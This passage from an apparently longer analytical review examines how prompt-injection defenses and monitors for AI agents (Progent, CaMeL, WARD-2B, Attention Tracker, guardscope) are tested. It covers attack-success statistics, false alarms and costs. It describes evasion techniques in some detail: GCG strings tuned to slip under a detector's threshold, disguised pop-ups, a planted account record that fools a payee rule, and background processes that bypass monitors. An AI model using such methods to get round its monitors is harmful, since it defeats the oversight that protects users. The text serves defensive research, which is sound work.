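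Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the disguise also softened the command to the agent, which then obeyed less often. Running the adaptive attack without Progent would have tested this, but their study did not include that condition. The 2.6% success rate would be good evidence that Progent stopped the disguised injections if they had worked on the undefended agent 25% of the time, but it would show almost nothing about Progent if they had worked only 3% of the time.

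The attack may even have helped in banking, where successes rose from four to eight. The increase of 1.8 points is larger than the standard deviation of either result (0.7 and 1.3), although Narisetty and colleagues dismiss it as within one standard deviation. Still, eight successes are too few to establish whether the attack helped.

The Slack results may also be flawed. Shi and colleagues found that one of AgentDojo's checks in that suite counts an attack as successful if the agent attempts the harmful call, even when Progent blocks it. They corrected those results by hand. Narisetty and colleagues describe no such correction, so Progent may have done better on Slack than they reported.

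The office suite can't measure Progent's security, because no attack succeeded there even without Progent. Including the suite lowers every mean attack success rate by a third. However, Progent did reduce the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack in this suite, from 56.3% to 28.5%.

Narisetty and colleagues conclude that Progent held against this particular attack. They say the result is consistent with fixed rules being harder to beat than detectors but doesn't establish it, and that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. They didn't try a gradient attack or one that uses only actions the rules already allow. All four work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this kind of defense, so they had an interest in a good result. Their caveats go against that interest, but they also call Progent "highly effective", which is more than the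 evidence supports.

*AutoDojo* offers better evidence for Progent because it includes the missing control, a test of the same attack on undefended agents. Its adaptive search succeeded in 52.4% of cases against GPT-4o-mini without a defense and 7.7% with Progent. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, the rates were 34.7% and 3.6%. The attack can clearly persuade an undefended agent, so Progent must have stopped most of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. However, the search ran for only six rounds per target, and *AutoDojo* doesn't report whether its success rate against Progent had levelled off by then.

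## Measuring attack success, false alarms and cost

ASR@k is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attack attempts succeeds. It rises with k, so testers should report it for several attempt budgets. Plotting it against k gives a budget curve, which a company can use to compare the risk from a thief who sends three emails with the risk from one who sends a hundred.

### Reading a budget curve

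Attackers had success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 at one, ten and a hundred attempts, which are three points on such a curve. The figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 says that Gray Swan took the attacks from a public competition and kept those that had worked on several models. The curve therefore measures what repeated tries with saved attacks can achieve, although Narisetty and colleagues call the attacker adaptive. The card charts the benchmark twice, once for instructions planted in outside content and once with direct attacks and jailbreaks added. Success rates were higher in the second chart, so anyone quoting a figure should say which chart it comes from.

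The last two rates are well below the 38% and 99% that independent attempts on equally hard cases would give. Differences between the cases can explain nearly all of the gap. Suppose that no attack ever works in 37% of cases, and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance in the other 63%. Then

ASR@k = 0.63 × (1 − 0.925ᵏ)

which gives 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, almost exactly the published figures. On this account, most of the breakable cases fall within a few dozen attempts, and the remaining attempts go into cases that never will.

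Other accounts fit just as well. If 60% of cases have a 7.8% chance per attempt and the other 40% have a 0.08% chance, the curve passes through 4.7%, 33.7% and 63.1%. But at 1,000 attempts, the earlier account predicts 63% and this one predicts 82%. A tester therefore shouldn't extend a budget curve beyond the last measured point.

Attempts may also depend on one another. Saved attacks that are variants of one trick tend to fail together, which flattens the curve. An attacker that learns from its failures, like those in Jain and colleagues' benchmark, makes the curve steeper.

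This affects how a tester should calculate ASR@k. With saved attacks the order is arbitrary, so if c of n attempts succeeded in a scenario, the chance that a random selection of k includes a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 successes in 100 attempts, this gives 27% for k = 10. The tester then averages over the scenarios. The formula is wrong for an adaptive search, because attempt 80 was written in the light of the first 79. There the tester should count the scenarios in which the first success came at attempt k or earlier.

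For a more recent model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's system card of September 2026 reports attack success rates of 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at fifteen. These figures come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark with different attacks, so the drop from 33.6% to 0.7% at ten attempts doesn't measure progress. On the newer benchmark, Claude Opus 5 reached 4.8% at fifteen attempts and the best competing model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2%. Fable 5.1's rates also rest on only five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate per run would be about 0.02% to 0.16%.

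### Counting attempts or counting scenarios

The Fable 5.1 card also contains a much harder test. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, after training on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, which trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both versions of the attacker with and without its probes, which are learned monitors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. All the rows are for models with reasoning mode on.

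| Model and attacker | Successful attempts, without probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, without probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, earlier Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5, stronger Shade | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the successful attempts on Fable 5.1 but saved only two scenarios, so the monitor looks very useful in the first pair of columns and nearly useless in the second. The probes slow the attacker down. If all the scenarios were equally hard, the attacker would need an average of 1.8 attempts to succeed without the probes and 7.8 with them. That helps a company that notices the first few failed attempts and blocks the sender, but not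 one that lets the attacker continue to 200 attempts.

Anthropic describes this attacker as highly permissive, since a real attacker would not have practised on the exact scenarios. Even so, the result is very different from the 1.0% on saved attacks.

Percentages of attempts can be hard to interpret on their own. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that improved safeguards reduced the share of individual attacks that succeeded from 8.0% to 1.4%. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so a rate of 1.4% could mean that attacks succeeded once or twice in nearly every environment, or that they succeeded almost every time in a few environments and never in the rest. A company needs to know which of these happened to judge whether a persistent attacker will get in.

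### Taking the best attack in each scenario

A tester with several attacks should combine their results within each scenario before averaging. Imagine that the invoice company tests three fraudulent emails in ten scenarios. The notice of new bank details works in scenarios 1, 2 and 3, the overdue reminder in 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the corrected invoice in 7 and 8. The three success rates are 30%, 40% and 20%. Their average is 30%, and the most successful email reaches 40%. But an attacker who sends all three gets paid in eight scenarios out of ten. In general,

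(1/n) Σᵢ maxₐ w(i, a) ≥ maxₐ (1/n) Σᵢ w(i, a)

where w(i, a) is 1 if attack a works in scenario i and 0 if it doesn't. The left side is the one that matters to the company. It does use three attempts per scenario, so the tester should report the 80% as ASR@3 and not set it beside another monitor's ASR@1.

The comparison should include the original attacks as well as the adapted ones, because an adapted attack can score lower than the original. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) adapted a handwritten injection to SecAlign, a defense that trains the model to ignore planted instructions. On one benchmark, the adapted version scored 0.04 on average across the attacker's tasks and the original scored 0.06, where 1 would mean that the model always did what the attacker wanted. The adapted text was about twice as long, which may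 have confused the model. GCG scored 0.24 in its standard form and 0.46 when adapted, on a sample of 50 cases.

### When no attack succeeds

Suppose that a tester tries 60 attacks and all of them fail. If the true success rate were p, and the attacks were independent, this would happen with probability (1 − p)⁶⁰. That probability is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

so 4.9% is the upper 95% confidence limit. A higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer, here 5%. A tester who wants the limit to be 1% needs about 300 failures in a row, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

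When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate, but only if the tests are independent. In a browser test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic combined its probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and no attack succeeded in 110 environments with ten attempts each. Attempts on the same page and task tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to divide by the 110 environments, which gives a limit of 2.7%, than by the 1,100 attempts, which gives 0.3%.

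More seriously, the 2.7% limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the ones tested. Anthropic's 110 environments used attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the limit doesn't cover attacks written against the newer model and its monitors.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, show how far wrong such a limit can be. They used pop-ups to attack web agents protected by WARD-2B, a detector that judges a page from the user's task, a screenshot and the page's code. In 57 cases from an older benchmark, whose pop-ups openly state the malicious request, no attack got past WARD-2B in any of three runs. Counting cases rather than runs, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 5%. Zhang and colleagues then wrote pop-ups that look like ordinary notices, such as a session-expired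 message, with a harmful link behind the button. On the same agent with the same detector, these succeeded in 87.0% of runs before anyone had adapted them to WARD-2B, a result that no statistical analysis of the 57 cases could have predicted. The old pop-ups were also weaker attacks, succeeding in 35.1% of runs without a detector, compared with 89.3% for the new ones.

### A perfect AUC and a 69% miss rate

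If a learned monitor flags every text whose score s reaches a threshold t, its two error rates are

false negative rate = P(s < t for an attack)
false positive rate = P(s ≥ t for harmless text)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. It doesn't depend on the threshold t, and it equals 1 whenever every attack outscores every harmless text.

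Jia and colleagues tested two detectors at their actual operating thresholds. The tests used OpenPromptInjection, a set of seven language tasks such as spam detection, and MMLU-PI, which the team built from multiple-choice exam questions.

| Detector and benchmark | AUC | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, OpenPromptInjection | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
| PromptGuard, MMLU-PI | 0.75 | 84% | 0% |
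| Attention Tracker, OpenPromptInjection | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker, MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |

Attention Tracker's perfect AUC and 69% miss rate in the last row come from the same test, although Narisetty and colleagues describe it as perfect on standard benchmarks and poor on another set of injections. This can happen if, for example, harmless texts score between 0.05 and 0.15, attacks score between 0.25 and 0.70, and the threshold is 0.50. Every attack scores higher than every harmless text, so the AUC is perfect, but most attacks fall below the threshold and pass. A threshold of 0.20 would catch them all, but finding it requires labelled examples of this kind of text, which a company doesn't have for attacks it hasn't yet seen. PromptGuard, by contrast, had a threshold so low that it flagged nearly everything.

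AUC can even rank the less useful of two detectors higher. Suppose detector A scores 90% of attacks above all harmless texts and the other 10% below them, so its AUC is 0.90. Detector B scores 5% of harmless texts above all attacks and the rest below them, so its AUC is 0.95. If a company can accept false alarms on at most 1% of harmless texts, detector A catches 90% of attacks and detector B catches none.

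An adaptive attacker only needs to score just below the detector's threshold. Jia and colleagues used GCG to optimise a short string placed before the injection, so that it would both evade Attention Tracker and make the model follow the injected instruction. The miss rate rose from 0% to 66% on OpenPromptInjection and from 69% to 100% on MMLU-PI. When the search could also reword the injected instruction, the miss rate on OpenPromptInjection reached 96%. These rates come from only 50 and 25 cases and a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but every text that got past the detector also made the model carry out the attacker's task. Evaluations of a deployed monitor should therefore report the miss rate at the threshold in use, measured on attacks designed to score just below it.

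### Retraining a detector on new attacks

The obvious response to a new attack is to add it to the detector's training data. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the detector WARD-2B on two kinds of agent. The computer-use agent sees only screenshots, while the browser-use agent also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. They retrained the detector on their attack pages, then tested it on those pages and on harmless pop-ups. The harmless pop-ups included copies of their own pop-ups with a legitimate notice and no harmful link.

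| | Computer-use agent, before | Computer-use agent, after | Browser-use agent, before | Browser-use agent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 91.5% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Harmless copies of the new pop-ups flagged | 1.1% | 38.9% | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| Harmless pop-ups from the older benchmark flagged | 0% | 45.6% | 0% | 42.1% |

The retrained detector seems to have learned partly to flag pop-ups in general. The evidence that it is secure is also weaker than the evidence that it raises false alarms, because the attack pages were fixed and Zhang and colleagues report no new adaptive search against the retrained version. An attacker might find a notice that it accepts, whereas the false alarms would begin as soon as it was deployed.

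How much these false alarms would matter depends on how often the agent meets such pop-ups. If one page in twenty has one, a false alarm rate of 38.9% on pop-ups means false alarms on about 2% of pages. A tester therefore needs two samples of harmless material: ordinary traffic, to estimate the daily number of false alarms, and difficult cases that resemble attacks, to find out what the detector has learned. For the invoice assistant, the difficult cases would be genuine notices that a supplier has changed banks.

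The sample of ordinary runs also has to be large. None of the detectors in the study flagged anything in 60 runs on plain pages and pages with cookie banners. These runs covered 20 pages three times each, so the upper limit on the false positive rate is about 5% if the runs were independent and 14% if only the pages were.

A monitor can miss most attacks and still raise many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, with up to ten attempts per page. DeAction, which checks each proposed action against the user's task, was the most effective defense on the browser-use agent, but the attacks still succeeded in 74.1% of runs. It also raised an alarm in 43 of the 60 harmless runs. SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, raised no false alarms and let only 15.9% of fixed attacks succeed, but adapting the attacks increased their success rate to 80.6%.

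### Why most alarms are false

Even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than catches, because attacks are rare. Consider a service that screens 100,000 tool calls a day for many customers, 10 of them malicious. Its monitor detects 90% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. Each day it catches 9 attacks, misses 1 and raises

0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If checking an alarm takes two minutes, the checking takes about 34 hours a day, and people who see a hundred false alarms for every real one are likely to start approving them without looking. If the monitor blocks calls automatically, it stops 1,000 legitimate actions to prevent 9 harmful ones.

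More generally, if a share π of calls is malicious, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Raising d from 90% to 100% in the example catches one more attack a day but leaves the 1,000 false alarms unchanged. For half of the alarms to be real, the service would have to reduce f to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 legitimate calls. Showing with 95% confidence that f is that low takes about 33,000 legitimate calls without a false alarm, which is feasible with recorded traffic but far more than the 60 runs above.

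The 90% detection rate also probably comes from tests on fixed attacks. If attackers adapt and the rate falls to 20%, the monitor still raises 1,000 false alarms but catches only 2 attacks.

A slower second monitor that reviews only the flagged calls can reduce the number of false alarms people see. If it confirms 95% of the real attacks but only 5% of the false alarms, people see about 50 false alarms and 8 or 9 attacks a day. This assumes that the second monitor makes different mistakes from the first, which the tester should verify by attacking both monitors together.

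### Utility, delay and computing cost

False alarms add up over a task. If an agent makes 30 tool calls per task and the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of calls, independently, it interrupts 26% of tasks. Testers should therefore measure how many legitimate tasks the agent completes with the monitor on and off, as well as the error rate per call.

The cleanest comparison changes nothing but the safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Its cybersecurity classifier had intervened in tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. (This classifier guards against misuse by the user, not against prompt injection, but the method of comparison is the same.)

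A poorly chosen baseline can hide such a loss. The developers of SecAlign and a similar defense, StruQ, had reported that their training didn't harm the model's answers. They had used a language model to compare answers from the defended and undefended versions with those of an older, very different model, and the two versions won about equally often. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended versions directly with the undefended one, SecAlign won 36% of comparisons and StruQ 22%, whereas equal quality would mean winning about half. On OpenPromptInjection's tasks, which have known answers, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.48 with SecAlign and to 0.54 with StruQ.

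One safeguard can also weaken another. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier is triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger Shade attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were among those requests, with none among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier may have left Fable 5.1 with the easier cases, but the result is a good reason to test a monitor together with everything else that will be running. Anthropic's tables of injection results also leave out how often the probes flag harmless content, so a customer can't tell whether the lower success rates come with more false alarms.

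Evaluations should also report delay per task. A monitor that adds 0.8 seconds to each call adds 24 seconds to a task with 30 calls. Reporting only the average delay understates the effect of the slowest responses, since a delay that affects one call in a hundred will affect about a quarter of such tasks.

Computing cost depends mainly on how much text the monitor reads and how large its model is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, a Fable 5.2 judge that reads 5,000 tokens and writes 100 costs 4.4 cents per call, or $4,400 a day for 100,000 calls. If a small classifier passes on only the most suspicious 2% of calls, the judge costs $88 a day, but attacks that score below the classifier's threshold never reach the judge.

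### Comparing two monitors

Suppose the service is choosing between a small classifier and a language-model judge, and has attacked each in the same 40 scenarios. The figures are invented.

| | No monitor | Classifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 20% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| ASR@10 | 55% | 35% | 15% |
| ASR@100 | 80% | 75% | 45% |
| False alarms per day | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Legitimate tasks completed without interruption | 90% | 89% | 77% |
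| Delay per call | None | 0.05 s | 1.2 s |
| Computing cost per day | $0 | $20 | $4,400 |

The tester should run a new adaptive search against each monitor, with the same budget. If both monitors have adjustable thresholds, the tester should first set them to the same false positive rate on the same legitimate traffic. Otherwise, one monitor may look better only because its threshold is stricter. The tester should also run a new search after changing a threshold, since the old attacks were developed against the old one. The judge here answers only yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust, and the tester has to count its false alarms against it.

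Testing both monitors on the same scenarios makes the comparison more precise. At ten attempts, the attacker broke 14 scenarios with the classifier and 6 with the judge. If it broke 4 scenarios with both monitors, it broke 10 only with the classifier and 2 only with the judge. Two equally good monitors would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the judge is probably harder to beat.

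Whether it is worth the money depends on the attackers. If checking and releasing a false alarm costs $5, the classifier costs $270 a day in total and the judge $6,900, a difference of $6,630. Against attackers who make ten attempts each, the judge prevents 20 more successes per hundred attackers. With an average loss of $1,500, it pays for itself once there are about 22 attackers a day. The break-even point is 88 a day if they make one attempt each and 15 if they make a hundred. If a single fraud can cost $50,000, one ten-attempt attacker a day is more than enough to justify the judge. (None of this includes the value of customers' time, and the judge adds 36 seconds to a job with 30 calls.)

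## Monitors that enforce rules, and the actions they never see

An attacker beats a classifier or a language-model judge by finding wording that it misjudges. Several research groups have built agent defenses around monitors that apply a fixed rule in ordinary code, without judging wording. These monitors can still fail if the rule itself is wrong or if the harmful action never reaches the monitor.

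### The reference monitor

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a protected resource against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues apply Anderson's three requirements to agents. The monitor must always be invoked, so that no action gets around it. It must be tamperproof, so that an attacker who has taken over the agent can't change the monitor or its rules. It must also be small enough for people to verify all of it.

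For the invoice assistant, a check on the payee and the amount might take twenty lines of code, which anyone can read. The check is tamperproof if the assistant cannot edit the supplier list. Whether it is always invoked depends on what else the assistant can do. If the assistant can run programs, one of them could bypass the check by contacting the bank directly.

A language model cannot meet the third requirement, because nobody can work out from its weights how it will decide. Narisetty and colleagues note that a monitor also becomes harder to verify when a language model writes the monitor's policy, as in Progent.

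### How Progent decides

In Progent, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet stated conditions. When the agent proposes a tool call, ordinary code finds the rules for that tool, checks the forbidding ones first, and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule's conditions hold, the code blocks the call and tells the agent why, so the agent can continue the task another way.

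The first policy is often too strict. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, which the policy does not allow. The language model may therefore propose a new policy after each tool call. It decides whether an update is needed without seeing the tool's result, which an attacker may have written, but it sees the result when it writes the update.

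A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P. Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

the update only removes permissions, and Progent adopts it automatically. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. In the example, permission to post on Slack is an expansion, while limiting the posts to the user's own account is a narrowing.

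Shi and colleagues prove that permissions cannot grow without approval. In their main result, Progent cut the ASR on AgentDojo to 1.0%, but it was set to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore had no effect, and the low rate came from the rules that GPT-4o wrote. The ASR was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed throughout the task, and 0% when a person reviewed that policy and every expansion. On Agent Security Bench, Progent with automatic approval cut the ASR from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

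Narrowing a policy isn't always safe either. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay last week's invoices, and the first policy allows payments to any account because the request doesn't specify one. The assistant reads the forged email, and the language model proposes an update that allows payments only to the account ending in 9052. This update removes permissions, so Progent would adopt it without anyone's approval.

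### How CaMeL decides

CaMeL, developed at Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how it works. A "privileged" model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs a fact from an email, a second, "quarantined" model without tools extracts it. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

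An injection can therefore change a value but not the plan. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the agent takes a recipient's address from an email containing an injection. The injection cannot change the subject or body of the agent's message, and the address keeps its "untrusted" label because it came from the email.

The policy must then specify how to handle an untrusted address, which is a serious problem for the invoice assistant. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules forbids transfers whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. It would block payment of the forged invoice, but also of every genuine invoice that arrives by email. The company could relax the rule for accounts on its supplier list, but its security would then depend on that list.

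According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and that none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the two agents' task performance as comparable, but that depends on the model. In *AutoDojo*'s tests without an attack, CaMeL reduced task completion from 66.7% to 26.3% with GPT-4o-mini and from 89.5% to 38.6% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

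CaMeL is also harder to verify than a short list of rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's interpreter inherits features of Python that make programs hard to analyse without running them, and proposes a purpose-built language instead.

### Ten defenses against the same adaptive attack

*AutoDojo* tested Progent, CaMeL, and eight other defenses. Its attacker received only each injection's success rate, not the identity of the defense. In each of six rounds per target, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the five best injections so far, analyzed why they had worked or failed, and wrote a new one. Each injection had to work for several user requests, since someone who plants text on a web page can't know which tasks users will give the agents that read it.

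The test used five models and 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites. It left out the office suite, where agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Defense | Type | Tasks completed without an attack | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
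| Spotlighting | Prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | System-level | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | System-level | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

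The system-level defenses restrict the agent's actions instead of looking for malicious text. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument comes from untrusted content. DRIFT holds the agent to a plan made from the user's request, but it also uses a language model to judge whether instructions in the data conflict with the user's task.

*AutoDojo* concludes that adaptive attacks generally worked better against system-level defenses that still used a learned component at runtime. The main evidence is DRIFT, whose attack success rate (ASR) rose from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini, from 3.9% to 9.0% with Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.3% to 1.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL's ASR rose by at most one case on any of the five models, and all its failures were in the travel suite.

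This pattern is plausible but rests on very few systems. Progent also uses a language model at runtime, to revise its rules. Adaptation slightly lowered its ASR with GPT-4o-mini but raised it from 1.5% to 3.6% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. The test may also have understated how vulnerable Progent and DRIFT are. To save money, *AutoDojo* developed its attacks against versions of these defenses that used GPT-OSS-120B as their language model, then measured the results on versions that used GPT-4o. An attacker who practised on the GPT-4o versions could do better.

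The difference between filters and system-level defenses was largest when the user left the choice of action to outside content, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks on these requests succeeded in 46% to 54% of cases against PIGuard, Protect AI and DataFilter. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. On many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read information, which blocked both the attacker's changes and the ones the user wanted.

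The drop in completed tasks was much larger on *AgentDyn*, whose tasks require the agent to follow some of the instructions it finds. With Progent, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of tasks when nobody was attacking, down from 46.7%, and 12.7% of adaptive attacks still succeeded. With ROPE, the agent completed 43.3% of tasks, and 2.9% of attacks succeeded. *AutoDojo* did not test CaMeL on *AgentDyn* because it would have needed manually written policies for each suite.

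On this evidence, rule-enforcing monitors resist adaptive attack better than learned filters do. But the attacker had six rounds and no knowledge of the defense, far less than the attackers who broke the learned monitors had. The June 2026 reproduction of Progent adds little, since its attack may simply have been weak. (Toyoda and colleagues call that reproduction the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, which overlooks *AutoDojo*.)

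### The output filter that never leaked

The output filter for which Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks is another monitor made of ordinary code. (They describe three runs of 5,000 attacks on each of two configurations, which would make 30,000.)

Their explanation is that an input filter has to anticipate every way of asking for a secret, whereas an output filter only has to look for a few known strings. This argument holds only if the secret appears word for word, since an encoded answer gets past the output filter.

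The scoring program counted a leak only if the response contained one of three secret strings, the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words of the system prompt, so a paraphrase of the instructions would not have counted. The chatbot had no tools and each attack was a single message, so the result isn't evidence about actions such as payments or about longer conversations. Deep and colleagues also saw attackers learn about the secrets from changes in how the model refused. An output filter that searches for fixed strings can't stop this, and their scoring program couldn't detect it.

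### What to test instead of detection

A rule-enforcing monitor always returns the same decision for the same call under the same policy, so a tester can send it tool calls directly, without running an agent. This imitates an agent that does whatever the attacker wants, so a harmful call that the monitor blocks in this test would stay blocked however persuasive the injection was.

Testing starts with the policy itself. The tester needs a list of actions that must never happen and a list of legitimate ones, including rare ones such as a refund. If a language model writes the policy, one good policy is weak evidence that its others will be good, so the tester should generate policies for many differently worded requests. CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express some requirements, such as Nikolaou and colleagues' example of an incident ticket that the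 agent must resolve or escalate before it finishes. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs, although the check simplifies loops and may reject some safe plans.

An attacker can also target the source of the trust labels. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that flags any transfer to an account that hadn't appeared earlier in the account data as a sender or recipient. On recorded runs from AgentDojo's banking suite, the rule flagged 403 of 576 successful attacks. They then inserted one line into the text the agent had read. The line looked like an account record naming the attacker, and it caused the rule to treat the attacker as a known payee in 94.0% of the runs it had flagged. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99.0% of its flagged runs.

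Kekatos and colleagues repaired the rule by accepting an account as known only if it appeared in the answer to a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line then never worked. Detection and false alarms on the original recordings stayed the same, so a fixed test would have rated the two versions of the rule equally secure. The repair does not help if the attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup. Labels can also be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues note that one system, FIDES, treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it.

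User approvals need to be tested with users. Many tasks require the agent to act on untrusted content, and the usual solution is to ask the user, who may approve requests without reading them. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. But if each task had ten updates, each with an independent 6% chance of needing approval, about 46% of tasks would interrupt the user at least once. The 0% ASR with human review is what a careful reviewer can achieve, and a busy bookkeeper may approve more harmful requests. The tester should therefore mix harmful requests with genuine ones and measure how many of each the company's own staff approve.

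An attacker may also do harm through permitted actions. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the user's task requires, such as persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. At the invoice company, an approved supplier could inflate a bill but keep it under the ceiling. The tester should ask what the worst outcome would be if the agent made only allowed calls. The same test should cover harmful text, since neither Progent nor CaMeL is designed to stop an injection that only makes a summary misleading.

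Side channels let information escape through something other than the data the monitor checks. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two against their own system, one of which used errors the attacker could trigger. To test for side channels, an evaluator can change only a secret value and check whether anything an outsider can observe, including delays and refusals, also changes.

### Fifteen ways for an agent to act

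All these tests assume that the action reaches the monitor. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to find out when it does. They list fifteen paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight placements for a monitor, including no monitor. The table shows how many of the paths each placement should cover, according to their analysis. "Prevented" means something other than the policy, such as a network block, stops the action.

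| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for remote tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The same, with local tool calls also sent through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Permission system plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
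| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

Five paths bypass every monitor placed outside the kernel, so combining those monitors doesn't close the gaps. These paths include a background process that keeps running after the tool call that started it ends, and a job that the agent gives a scheduler to run later. A kernel monitor misses only tools whose effects stay in the agent's own memory, and a monitor inside the agent can check those.

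Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the fifteen paths in practice: direct operations by the agent's process, direct network connections, tool calls over HTTP, and tool calls to a local program. The other eleven paths and everything in the last column rest on analysis alone. Their test replays fifteen fixed actions (several for each of the four paths) without a language model, while a separate sensor records what happens in the kernel. guardscope compares the monitor's log with the sensor's record and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. If the monitor reports that it denied an action, guardscope confirms that the sensor recorded no trace of it.

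Together, a permission system and a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes and reading credentials, took effect unchecked. The kernel monitor ActPlane did much worse than the table suggests, checking seven actions and missing eight, including all seven tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues treat the 13 paths as the most a kernel monitor could cover, since actual coverage depends on which events it is set to intercept.

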